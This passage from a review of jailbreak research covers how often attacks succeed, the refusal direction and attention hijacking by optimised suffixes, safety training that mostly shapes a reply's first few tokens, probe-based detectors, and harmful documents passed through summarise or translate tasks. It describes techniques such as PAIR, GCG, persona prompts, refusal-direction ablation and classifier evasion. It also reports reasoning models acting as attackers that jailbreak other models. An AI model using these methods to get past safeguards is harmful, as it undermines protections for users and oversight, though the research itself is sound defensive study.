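As a control, Hagendorff and colleagues put each request directly to the targets. DeepSeek-V3 gave the most top-scoring replies, on about 4% of requests. The rise from 4% to 90% is large enough to show that the conversations had an effect. But each target had one chance to fail in the control and 40 across the four conversations, so some of the rise may come from the extra attempts. A fairer control would have asked each question directly 40 times.

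The attackers also differed in how often they succeeded. DeepSeek-R1 obtained a top-scoring reply from at least one target on 90% of the requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, and Qwen3 235B on only 13%. Qwen's messages often revealed its plan to the target, or dropped the attacker role and started arguing for safety. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to stop after succeeding, while Grok 3 Mini kept prompting for more detail.

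Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which each more capable generation of models becomes better at breaking the safeguards of earlier ones. Four attackers are too few to establish such a trend, and Qwen3's failures had more to do with discretion than with ability. Small models can also be trained to jailbreak much larger ones. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey that now covers later work, describes attackers with only a billion parameters that learned to do this through reinforcement learning.

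The attackers weren't very inventive either. They used flattery or rapport-building in 85% of cases and an educational or research pretext in 69%, and most of their strategies were already in the instructions they had received. The experiment's main contribution is showing that an ordinary reasoning model, given a page of instructions, could now carry out the kind of patient, multi-turn attack that used to take a skilled person's time.

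### Why the success rates are hard to compare

DeepSeek-V3 appears in three of these studies, with quite different attack success rates. Hong and colleagues argue that a success rate describes a whole set-up, never an attack alone. To test this, they ran 20 attacks and nine defences on 11 models, using the same 100 harmful requests, for 1,662 combinations. Each attack sent the target a single message, so their results don't cover pressure that builds gradually over several turns.

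Attacks can make a small model look safer than it is. Ministral-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 55.2% of the requests when asked directly, but to only 24.8% on average under attack, in many cases because it couldn't follow a request that the attack had rewritten as code, reversed text or pictures made of characters. Across the five small open models, attacks turned a harmful answer into a harmless one 20.3% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the six hosted models. Any study that compares refusal with summarising will face the same problem, because a model that can't follow the attack can still score well on refusal.

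Because a hosted model gives attackers less access than an open one, an attack that is easy on the open model may be impossible on the hosted one, so the two models' worst cases come from different lists of attacks.

How often models answer without any attack depends on which requests are tested. Hong and colleagues chose 50 requests that models often answer without an attack and 50 that they rarely answer. Using only the first 50 would have made every model look worse.

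The choice of judge can matter more than all of these. Hong and colleagues judged the saved outputs of one attack, ABJAttack, in three ways. ABJAttack disguises a request as an analysis task. The first two columns of results use the same classifier, which needs a description of the harmful behaviour to look for. The researchers gave it the disguised prompt in one column and the original request in the other. The last column uses a different judge, which receives only the output. The rows show which helper model wrote the disguised prompts. The target was always Qwen3-8B.

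| Helper model | Judged against the disguised prompt | Judged against the original request | Judged on the output alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 89% | 18% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94% | 10% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 6% | 43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83% | 3% | 27% |

The judge rates the same replies mostly harmful or mostly harmless depending on one setting. The first setting may count the prompt's harmful wording against the reply, and the second may miss a harmful reply to a reworded question. Hong and colleagues preferred the third judge but had no human labels to show which was right.

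The last column of the table also shows that changing only the helper model moved the success rate from 27% to 61%. The best helper was Vicuna-13B, by far the oldest, partly because it never refused to help, while GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 refused to write some of the prompts.

Rankings of whole families change just as easily. On hosted models, attacks that disguise or encode the request had a 2.3-point advantage under defences, but they were 1.7 points behind when one method, CodeChameleon, was excluded. It is therefore hard to call any family the most dangerous, and the agreement between studies is weaker than it appears from their summaries.

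Success rates also depend on whether researchers count attempts or requests that succeed at least once. Suppose a researcher writes ten prompts for each of ten harmful requests, and 30 of the 100 attempts succeed. The success rate per attempt is 30%. If all 30 successes belong to the same three requests, the rate per request is also 30%, which suggests that the model guards most subjects well. If each request has three successes, the rate per request is 100%, which suggests that a persistent attacker can get anything.

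The gap between success rates per request and per variant is large in practice. *AB jailbreaking* presents a hybrid attack in which a model writes several variants of each prompt and an optimiser then adds a suffix. The attack's average success rate on five open models is 93% per request but 55.7% per variant. Hagendorff and colleagues' 97% is also a rate per request, based on 36 conversations for each request.

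### Whether a jailbroken answer is useful

A model that has stopped refusing may still give a bad answer. Judges have trouble detecting this, because checking instructions for something dangerous takes expertise and nobody wants to test them. Nikolić and colleagues avoided the problem by making models refuse harmless questions with checkable answers. They told or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse questions on mathematics or biology, then jailbroke the models. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school maths problems to be about bombs or drugs, so that its existing safety training made it refuse them.

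They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the original accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

tax = (accuracy before refusal training − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy before refusal training

Jailbroken accuracy counts only replies in which the jailbreak got past the refusal. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of a set of school maths problems. PAIR reduced this accuracy by about 91%, to roughly 8%. Many-shot jailbreaking reduced accuracy very little, but on the biology questions it got past the refusal less than 20% of the time. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and TAP succeeded in more than 99% of cases, and the largest loss of accuracy was 26%.

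Simply telling the model to disregard the instruction to refuse restored its full accuracy, so refusal training didn't cause the losses. The losses also didn't vary consistently with problem difficulty or model size. With most attacks, the 405-billion-parameter Llama lost about as much accuracy as the 8-billion-parameter one.

These experiments are unusual in measuring both whether a model refuses and how well it does the task under the same change to a prompt. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between the two across attacks. On school maths, for example, GCG and TAP got past the refusal about equally often but reduced accuracy by very different amounts. An attack's effect on refusal is therefore a poor guide to its effect on ordinary performance. Because the experiments compare attacks, they don't show whether models that are robust in one respect are robust in the other.

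Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic reported more worrying results in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and measured accuracy on five sets of science questions, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, but Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning at maximum effort, lost only 7.7%.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. The largest losses in the 2025 study came from PAIR and TAP, in which a fairly weak model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrites the prompt and may change or drop details of the question. The 28 jailbreaks in the 2026 study are fixed templates that keep the question intact, and 19 of them encode it in a cipher. A more capable model can decode a harder cipher, but it can't restore a number that the attacker's model has left out. This is probably the main reason capability helped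 in one study and not the other. In transcripts from three of the models, Zhu, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between successful decoding and correct answers.

Other differences in method would also tend to raise the scores that Zhu, Wang and colleagues found. The team tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker might. All their questions were multiple-choice, so a confused model could still get about a quarter right by guessing among four options, while it would almost never guess the answer to a maths problem.

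Jailbreaks still lowered performance somewhat in even the strongest models on questions that need several steps of reasoning. The average loss across all the models was 21.8% on the set that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the set that required the least. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, some of the jailbreaks lowered performance by an average of 40% in a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training.

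Most of the 28 jailbreaks also fail against the safety classifiers that Anthropic now uses. The important exception is Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated black-box search for a prefix that gets past the classifier without changing the question. On 25 harmful biology prompts, it succeeded in evading the classifier 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. In the separate test on harmless questions, it reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2% at maximum effort. The prefixes that were best at evading the classifier did no more damage to the answers than the others.

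Zhu, Wang and colleagues therefore advise developers not to rely on jailbroken answers being poor when arguing that a model is safe to release. This seems right, even though they tested only one company's models and used harmless questions as a stand-in for harmful ones. A developer can't choose which jailbreak an attacker will use, so the jailbreak that reduces answer quality least matters more than the average one.

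## Measurements inside the model

Attack success rates show whether a jailbreak worked, but not how. A gibberish suffix and a role-play story might defeat refusal in the same way or in different ways. Researchers with white-box access can investigate this by measuring activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. If both attacks disrupted something that summarising also depends on, robustness in summarising would be more likely to carry over to refusal.

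### The refusal direction

A language model holds a vector for each token, and each layer adds something to it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction in these vectors that controls refusal. They ran 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. For each layer, and for each of the formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply, they calculated:

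r = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions

They kept the candidate that best switched refusal on and off for a separate set of instructions while changing little else.

Adding r to the activations at one layer makes a model more likely to refuse. To prevent refusal, Arditi and colleagues instead remove the part of every activation a that lies along r, at all layers and tokens:

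new activation = a − (a · u) u, where u is r scaled to a length of 1

Suppose the means are (4, 3) for harmful instructions and (1, −1) for harmless ones. Then r is (3, 4) and u is (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (2, 1) has a component of 2 along u, and removing it leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along u.

Removing this component largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding r made them refuse harmless ones, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. This is causal evidence because the behaviour changed when the researchers changed the activations.

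An equivalent edit to the weights makes the removal permanent. In the largest model of each family, the edit changed scores on general knowledge, science questions and school maths by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, fell by 1 to 3.5 points, perhaps because some of its questions are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss. Arditi and colleagues did not test summarising. If the edit affects summarising as little as it affects the other tasks, a model could lose its ability to refuse without any visible change in its summaries.

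However, refusal may not depend on the direction alone. The edited Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% of harmful requests without its default system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), but only 22.6% with it.

### How optimised suffixes suppress refusal

Arditi and colleagues also tested one optimised suffix on a small model, Qwen 1.8B. On harmful instructions, the activation at the last token before the reply normally pointed strongly along the refusal direction. It still did when they added a random suffix, but with the optimised suffix it looked much like the activation for a harmless instruction.

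"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" traced part of an optimised suffix's effect to attention, which passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally drew on the harmful instruction. With the suffix in place, they drew mainly on the suffix.

Evidence from one suffix on one model is weak, but Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) found a similar effect with 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma 2 2B in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. When they prevented the formatting tokens that precede the reply from attending to the suffix, nearly all of 1,000 sampled successful jailbreaks failed. They also copied the attention outputs at those tokens from successful attacks into failed ones with the same instruction, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

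To measure how far a suffix takes over, they calculate its share of the total attention output t at the last token before the reply. If c is the part of t that comes from the suffix:

share = (c · t) / (t · t)

If t is (4, 2) and the suffix contributes (3, 2), the suffix's share is 16/20, or 0.8, and the remaining (1, 0) has a share of 0.2. GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as the other kinds of suffix, including a handwritten jailbreak that pressed the model to open with agreement and cooperate. Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to have larger shares. Suppressing the effect at least halved GCG's success rate, with little loss of ordinary performance.

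This suggests that optimised suffixes work in an unusual way. But the comparison included only one style of handwritten jailbreak, and most of the analysis used a model with two billion parameters.

### Whether prompt-level jailbreaks work the same way

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) found signs that different types of jailbreak work through a shared process. For each type, they computed a vector by averaging the difference in activations between requests with the jailbreak and the same requests without it. They then subtracted each vector from a model's activations while it processed jailbreaks of various types that had previously succeeded.

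Across four models, subtracting a jailbreak vector reduced the average success rate of jailbreaks from 100% to between 0% and 14%, depending on the vector. Subtracting a random vector of the same size only reduced it to between 57% and 71%. The vector made from GCG suffixes reduced the rate to zero in all three models it was tested on, even though most of the test jailbreaks were ordinary readable prompts.

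These results are evidence that the jailbreaks have a common end result, but they don't show that the jailbreaks have the same cause. Adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse even harmless requests. If every jailbreak vector points partly away from refusal, subtracting any of them would push the model back towards refusing, however the jailbreak worked.

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) reached a nearly opposite conclusion from 35 attack methods and five models. They trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to predict whether a prompt would jailbreak the model. The probes were at least 70% accurate on attack methods included in the training data, and over 80% accurate for three of the models. Mean accuracy on methods left out of training was typically below 70%, and individual probes often did worse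 than guessing.

Kirch and colleagues infer that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt. The probes may instead have learned the style of particular templates, which would also explain why they failed on new ones. Either way, the two studies are compatible if jailbreaks begin differently but many end by weakening the same refusal signal.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

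A jailbroken model could comply because its activations no longer represent the request as harmful, or because they still do but the model doesn't refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in models' activations. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing whether the models judged the instruction harmful.

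Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, used both directions to compare three prompt-level jailbreaks on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They calculated the harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's instruction and the refusal direction at a formatting token after it. They also calculated a second version of each from the first 32 tokens of the reply. The table shows the pattern for successful attacks on Llama.

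| Attack | Harmfulness before the reply | Refusal before the reply | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN, a persona without rules | High | Low | High |
| PAIR, rewriting by another model | Low | High | High |
| CodeAttack, a request disguised as code | Low | Low | Moderate |

With DAN and PAIR, the signs of harm and refusal were strong once the model was writing the harmful answer, but it continued. Therefore, even prompt-level jailbreaks don't seem to share one internal process.

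PAIR is puzzling because its prompts can succeed even though they strongly activate the refusal direction. If that direction alone decided whether a model refuses, these prompts should fail. Chua and colleagues say in their summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, which does not fit their own result for PAIR.

They left out gradient-based attacks because Arditi and colleagues had already studied them. Optimised suffixes might belong near DAN, since they suppress refusal. Arditi and colleagues also discuss earlier work which found that these suffixes leave the representation of harmfulness largely unchanged. But those findings come from different models and methods. Ball and colleagues found that effective jailbreaks of many kinds lowered the harmfulness signal in most of the models they tested, though they measured it at a point where the activations may also reflect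 the decision to refuse.

Chua and colleagues then fine-tuned the models so that harmful prompts would activate both directions together. On Llama, PAIR's success rate fell from 47% to 6%, but CodeAttack's fell only from 35% to 29%. They attribute the smaller drop to CodeAttack leaving little of either signal for the training to strengthen.

However, ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples reduced PAIR's success rate further, to 4.7%, so the new method's link between the directions may not explain the drop. The new method more clearly helped the model avoid needless refusals. On one set of harmless requests, the model refused 3.5% after the new training and 23.9% after ordinary fine-tuning.

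### One direction or several

Arditi and colleagues call their result an existence proof and accept that the direction they found might represent something like danger instead of refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes later work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who used gradients to find families of directions that can each control refusal.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals over safety, missing abilities and unclear requests. Each category had its own direction, but steering along any of them produced a similar trade-off between refusing and refusing too often. The paper proposes that the directions share a core set of features, while other features mainly affect the style of the refusal. One direction can therefore be enough to trigger refusal even though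 others are also involved.

Researchers also choose which token position to measure. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), which compares multiple-choice with open-ended questions, takes activations from the last token of the prompt in one model and from the fifth-last in another. Nearly all this work uses open models, many with fewer than 15 billion parameters, so the findings may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

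### Safety training and the first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training mainly changes how a reply begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues compared the aligned and base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B on harmful answers, token by token. Each model's two versions gave very different probabilities for the first few tokens, but much more similar ones after that.

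Changing how a reply begins can be enough to make a model look safe. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 requests. When Qi and colleagues started its replies with a short apology and refusal, the rate fell to 2.1%, because text that begins with a refusal rarely goes on to give the requested answer.

The weakness is easiest to see by splitting up the probability of a harmful answer:

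p(harmful answer) = p(harmful opening) × p(rest of the answer, given that opening)

Suppose safety training lowers the first factor from 0.5 to 0.001 but leaves the second at 0.8. The product falls from 0.4 to 0.0008, but an attacker who can force the opening still succeeds 80% of the time, because only the second factor then applies.

This explains why several attacks on the opening of a reply work, including GCG, handwritten prompts that ask for an agreeable start, and attacks that insert the opening directly. When Qi and colleagues inserted the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned Llama 2 gave harmful replies 42.1% of the time.

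They tested the explanation by fine-tuning this model on 256 examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The success rate of the attack that plants five tokens fell to 2.8%, and GCG's fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one benchmark and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another. A judge preferred the model's ordinary answers to those of an older model 49.5% of the time, only slightly less than the 51.8% before fine-tuning.

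The reply's opening probably explains only part of GCG's success, since a fair number of its attacks survived. Ben-Tov and colleagues also found that blocking a suffix's influence usually stopped the attack even when the reply already began with agreement. Some newer models may also have deeper safety training, since planted openings barely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in tests by Li, Zhen and colleagues.

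### A possible counterpart in summarising

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned chat models on SamSum, a collection of chat conversations with summaries. Llama 2's ROUGE-1 score rose from 25.5 to 51.7, but its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Training Llama 2 to write database queries had a similar effect. Gemma also became much better at summarising, but its rate of harmful answers hardly changed.

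When changes to the first few tokens of the reply were penalised during this training, Llama 2 still reached a ROUGE-1 of 50.1 and gave harmful answers only 3.2% of the time. It could therefore learn most of what it needed for summarising without disturbing refusal. The experiment shows that a model can get better at summarising while getting worse at refusal, although it measured the quality of the summaries and not their stability under perturbation.

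A closer counterpart would be an internal signal that a small edit to an article suppresses, making the summary worse. The two kinds of attack may share some early steps, since both must act through attention. SummAttacker edits a word that already receives a lot of attention, while an optimised suffix draws attention away from the request. Later steps seem less alike, because the first few tokens largely determine whether a model refuses, whereas a wrong name or number can appear anywhere in a summary.

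One direct test would be to remove the refusal direction from a chat model and check whether its summaries became more sensitive to one-word edits. Arditi and colleagues found that removing this direction left scores on other tasks nearly unchanged, which suggests that the summaries would not become more sensitive, though those tests used unperturbed questions.

### Detecting jailbreaks from activations

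Developers might be able to detect jailbreaks from activations without fully explaining how they work. Kadali and Papalexakis ran harmless prompts and jailbreaks through eight open models and arranged each layer's activations in a three-dimensional array indexed by prompt, token position and vector component. They broke each array down into 20 simpler patterns and trained a small classifier on how strongly each prompt showed them. The classifier distinguished jailbreaks from harmless prompts well in every model, often from the early layers.

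Some of the eight were base models, which have no safety training to defeat. The classifier must therefore have relied at least partly on surface features of jailbreak prompts, such as long instructions to play a character, rather than on how the prompts overcome refusal.

Kadali and Papalexakis also used the classifier as a defence for a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed. The system skips any layer where the estimated probability of a jailbreak exceeds 0.7. It blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks and answered 94 of 100 harmless prompts normally. Skipping only the attention parts of those layers blocked 61 jailbreaks.

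The figure of 78 is on the high side because garbled output counted as a block, as did any harmless reply that the model would have given anyway. The test was also fairly easy, because its jailbreaks came from the same collection as the training set's, and neither set included optimised suffixes or PAIR. Most of the jailbreaks that got through were persona or role-play prompts.

Kramár and colleagues tested probes on a much larger commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in its products. These probes are designed to detect requests for help with cyber-attacks, whether or not the request includes a jailbreak. Running a probe requires very little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway.

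The simplest probe averages a score over every token, so it fails on long prompts. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a harmful request of 90 tokens is only one ten-thousandth of the tokens averaged. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected instead takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest result. The table compares both probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier.

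| | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful prompts missed** | | | |
| Short | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| With known jailbreaks added | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Rewritten as a story by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
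| Legitimate security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The selected probe did well on very long prompts, even though it was trained only on short prompts and multi-turn conversations. It also caught nearly all the known jailbreaks, which include added suffixes like GCG's, without being trained on them. But it missed more than 40% of the requests rewritten as stories. A likely reason is that a rewrite can hide the original request, while an added suffix leaves it in the prompt.

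A stricter probe can catch more of these rewrites, but one version that missed only 3.9% of them also flagged 44% of very long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds to avoid such false alarms, counting one on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. They also combined the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received only the roughly 8% of prompts for which the probe's score was inconclusive. The combination had a lower overall error rate than either alone, although the margins of error were wide. They still conclude that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

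## The same harmful document under different tasks

Most tests of refusal prompt a model to produce harmful text, but a user can also supply such a text and ask the model to summarise or translate it. A reply can then be both a good summary and a failure to refuse. Unlike the word-substitution tests, which changed the article a model had to summarise, the experiments described here keep the document fixed and vary the task.

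### How often Llama 2 refused each task

In *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2023) used GCG to make Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B answer 520 harmful requests, to get documents that a safety-trained model would not normally write. They collected 8,386 answers and kept 6,985 after removing those that were not in English or were too repetitive. They gave each document to Llama 2 once with each of seven instructions and once with no instruction. They counted a document as processed if the reply contained none of the refusal phrases on a fixed list.

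The table gives the share of documents that Llama 2 7B processed, both when the task was the only request and when it followed a request to summarise the same document. The most harmful subset is the 1,000 documents that a toxicity classifier scored highest.

| Task | All documents: alone | All: after summarising | Most harmful: alone | Most harmful: after summarising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise | 26.0% | 28.1% | 17.4% | 18.8% |
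| Judge the sentiment | 18.9% | 75.2% | 10.5% | 67.8% |
| Correct the capital letters | 16.0% | 27.9% | 7.1% | 18.1% |
| Answer a question about the text | 12.8% | 26.1% | 9.4% | 19.9% |
| Name the topic | 12.7% | 26.7% | 7.1% | 17.6% |
| No instruction | 11.6% | 13.3% | 7.2% | 8.1% |
| Predict the next sentence | 8.7% | 12.9% | 5.1% | 8.1% |
| Translate into Chinese | 7.7% | 29.2% | 2.3% | 21.0% |

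Llama 2 refused summarisation requests least often and translation requests most often, and averaging over five wordings of each instruction gave a similar pattern. It still refused about three-quarters of the summarisation requests. These differences appear only in models that refuse such documents at all. Fu and colleagues left out Vicuna, ChatGLM2 and Falcon because these models processed almost everything.

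### The effect of earlier replies

Fu and colleagues report that summarising first raised the success rate for translation by 813%, from 2.3% to 21.0% on the most harmful documents, or about 19 percentage points. For the larger Llama 2 13B, the rate on the same documents rose only from 5.7% to 11.0%. Even after summarising, most translation requests still failed.

They argue that doing the weakly guarded task first makes the model more likely to do the next one, and that merely making two requests doesn't explain the rise. The translation results support this, because starting with translation made Llama 2 less likely to do several other tasks. The sentiment analysis results don't support it, because the rate at which the model did that task rose from 35% to between 66% and 77% whichever other task came first, even translation. These rates are for 1,000 documents from BeaverTails, a collection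 of model answers that people have labelled as safe or unsafe. Sentiment analysis is also the task whose output reveals the least, since the model only has to say whether the text is positive or negative.

The first document doesn't need to be harmful either. In another test, the conversation began with two tasks on a fixed example and then moved to a new document. When the example was harmless, Llama 2 translated 43.9% of the most harmful documents, compared with 39.6% when the example was very harmful. Fu and colleagues suggest that the model keeps doing what it has been doing without reassessing each new text.

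A similar effect probably explains Fu and colleagues' best-known result on a commercial model. Gemini Pro processed 28 of 100 documents when asked for a summary and only 4 when asked for a translation, but the documents all went through one long conversation, where early refusals may have led to more refusals later. When they opened a new conversation for each document, Gemini Pro summarised 42 and translated 39, a difference too small to mean much.

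The scores are somewhat uncertain because Gemini sometimes refused in Chinese, and a search for English phrases would miss those refusals. Still, the result for separate conversations is the fairer comparison of tasks, and it gives little support to the idea that every model is especially vulnerable when summarising.

### An explanation based on training data

Fu and colleagues offer an explanation close to mismatched generalisation. Developers teach models to follow instructions using many ordinary language tasks, including summarising and translation, but safety training consists mainly of short harmful questions. A model may therefore learn to be useful with long documents and careful with questions. They call this speculation because they could not directly measure the balance between the two kinds of training.

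If safety training mostly covers short texts, models should refuse long ones less often. Fu and colleagues tested this prediction on the 1,000 longest harmful answers in BeaverTails, the 1,000 shortest and 1,000 chosen at random. Llama 2 processed the longest answers most often in every task except correcting capitalization and predicting the next sentence. The researchers think these two tasks may be rare in instruction training. The result is suggestive, but long answers may also differ from short ones in subject or severity.

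The explanation accounts less well for the difference between summarising and translation. Both are common in instruction training, so both should have been easy to get past Llama 2, but translation was the hardest. Correcting capital letters is rare in such training, yet it got past Llama 2 at one of the higher rates. Some other factor must separate the tasks, but the experiments don't identify it.

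### A newer study with a different ranking

Three years later, in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that translation was the most vulnerable task. They had a model without safety training answer 500 harmful questions five times each, and kept the 1,357 answers that OpenAI's Moderation API, a commercial classifier, flagged as harmful. These texts average about 311 tokens and fall into ten categories of hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence.

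Chu and colleagues paired each text with nine tasks and gave the pairs to nine models, from Vicuna to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They checked the replies for harm with the Moderation API, whose labels matched those of human annotators about 80% of the time. The table gives the share of harmful replies for each task, averaged over the models.

| Task | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Translate into traditional Chinese | 51.2% |
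| Summarise in detail | 40.0% |
| Explain with examples | 35.2% |
| Write a story based on the text | 32.5% |
| Polish the writing | 31.9% |
| Extend the text | 26.8% |
| Suggest how to spread its ideas to the public | 14.5% |
| Write posts in its style about an invented ethnic group | 9.5% |
| Write posts on its topic about the same group | 7.1% |

Models produced harmful replies most often when the task relied on the supplied text, and least often when it required mostly new writing. Chu and colleagues call all nine tasks harmless because the instructions contain nothing forbidden, but this is questionable for the last three. Someone who supplies a hateful text and asks for posts on the same topic about an ethnic group is asking for hate speech, and the models seem to have detected this in most cases.

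Across tasks, the average rate ranged from 4.3% for Llama 3 8B to 44.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-5.2 did worse than the much older GPT-4 Turbo, at 35.5% against 21.7%, but the difference varied a lot by subject. For texts about violence, GPT-5.2 gave harmful replies on an average of 7.3 of the nine tasks, compared with 1.6 for GPT-4 Turbo. For sexual content, GPT-5.2 did better, averaging 2.8 tasks against 3.7.

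The two violence categories contain 15% of the texts and account for about half of the overall gap. OpenAI may have decided to let newer models handle violent material more freely, in which case part of the apparent decline was deliberate. That explanation is less plausible for instructions on self-harm, where the average rose from 0.8 to 2.9 tasks.

### Why the two studies rank translation differently

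Fu and colleagues counted whether a model complied, while Chu and colleagues counted whether the output was harmful. The measures are related:

share of harmful replies = share of compliant replies × share of those that are harmful

A task with a higher compliance rate can still produce harmful output less often. Suppose a model summarises 60% of the documents it is given, and half of those summaries contain harmful material. If it translates only 40% of the documents but every translation is harmful, translation requests lead to harmful output 40% of the time and summary requests 30%. This is plausible because a summary can leave out the worst parts of a document, which a faithful translation would keep. In one reply that Chu and colleagues describe, the model wrote that a text used racist slurs to demean people and that such terms should be avoided. Both the annotators and the classifier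 labelled the reply harmless, but a search for refusal phrases would count it as compliance.

The two measures can also disagree in the other direction. Some models said they couldn't translate a text and then offered a "more polite" version that was still harmful. A phrase search would probably count these responses as refusals, while the classifier could count them as harmful.

The choice of measure probably isn't the whole explanation. In the first study, Llama 2 7B processed 26.0% of documents when asked to summarize them and 7.7% when asked to translate them. Even if every translation were harmful, translation would produce more harmful outputs than summarization only if fewer than 30% of the summaries were harmful. Fu and colleagues scored the harmfulness of the outputs separately and found that summaries were among the most harmful.

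Differences between models probably matter more. The first study's main results all come from two versions of Llama 2, while the second study's averages cover nine models from several developers. Gemini Pro's near-tie in separate conversations suggests that the low rate for translation was partly specific to Llama 2.

The documents also differ. The first set answers requests for criminal or dangerous help, such as how to make a bomb or commit tax fraud, while the second contains more hateful, sexual and violent writing. A model might treat a translation of instructions as more dangerous than a summary of them, but treat a translation and a summary of a violent scene the same way. This is a conjecture, because neither team compared the two kinds of text under both tasks.

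Length is a less likely explanation. Fu and colleagues give an average length of 1,520 without a unit. If they mean tokens, their documents are about five times as long as those of Chu and colleagues, but if they mean characters, the lengths are similar. Longer documents raised the rates for both summarising and translation in the first study, so length alone would not easily change which task had the higher rate.

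Chu and colleagues tested length by repeating a short hateful text up to each model's limit. This made little difference for most models. The harmful-reply rate for translation rose only in Llama 2, by up to 8 percentage points, and Llama 3, by up to 21. This partly agrees with the first study, which also used Llama 2, but suggests that the first study's result on length may not apply widely.

None of these experiments isolates the cause of the reversal. To test it directly, researchers could give the same documents to the same models under both tasks, in separate conversations, and score every reply for compliance and harm.

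### Whether models recognise the harm

A model might process a harmful text because it fails to detect the harm, or it might detect the harm and continue anyway. Chu and colleagues investigated this with 94 hateful texts and six older models, labelling the replies by hand. When they told the models to check the text for violations before translating it, the rate of harmful replies fell below 5% in five models and from 100% to 28% in the sixth, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models' actions also matched their own judgements of the text more than 93% of the time.

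Chu and colleagues conclude that the models can recognise harmful content but don't always use this ability. The intervention supports the first claim fairly well. But an instruction to check for violations also implies that the user wants the model to refuse if it finds one, so the drop may partly come from a change in how the model interprets the task. They also didn't run the check on harmless documents, so we don't know how many needless refusals it would cause.

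In another test, they asked for posts about a fictional character and varied only whether the model could use its own knowledge. Restricting GPT-4 Turbo to the supplied text raised its rate of harmful replies by 32 percentage points. The rise was 23 points for Vicuna, 13 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 9 for Gemma, while neither Llama model gave any harmful replies. Safety training may therefore be better at preventing harmful replies that draw on a model's own knowledge than those that copy text from a user.

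Chu and colleagues read 500 examples from a large public collection of human preferences used in safety training and found none that resembled translating a harmful text. This fits the earlier explanation from Fu and colleagues, but that explanation remains conjecture because companies also train their models on private data, and nobody has tested it by adding such examples to the training of the same commercial models.

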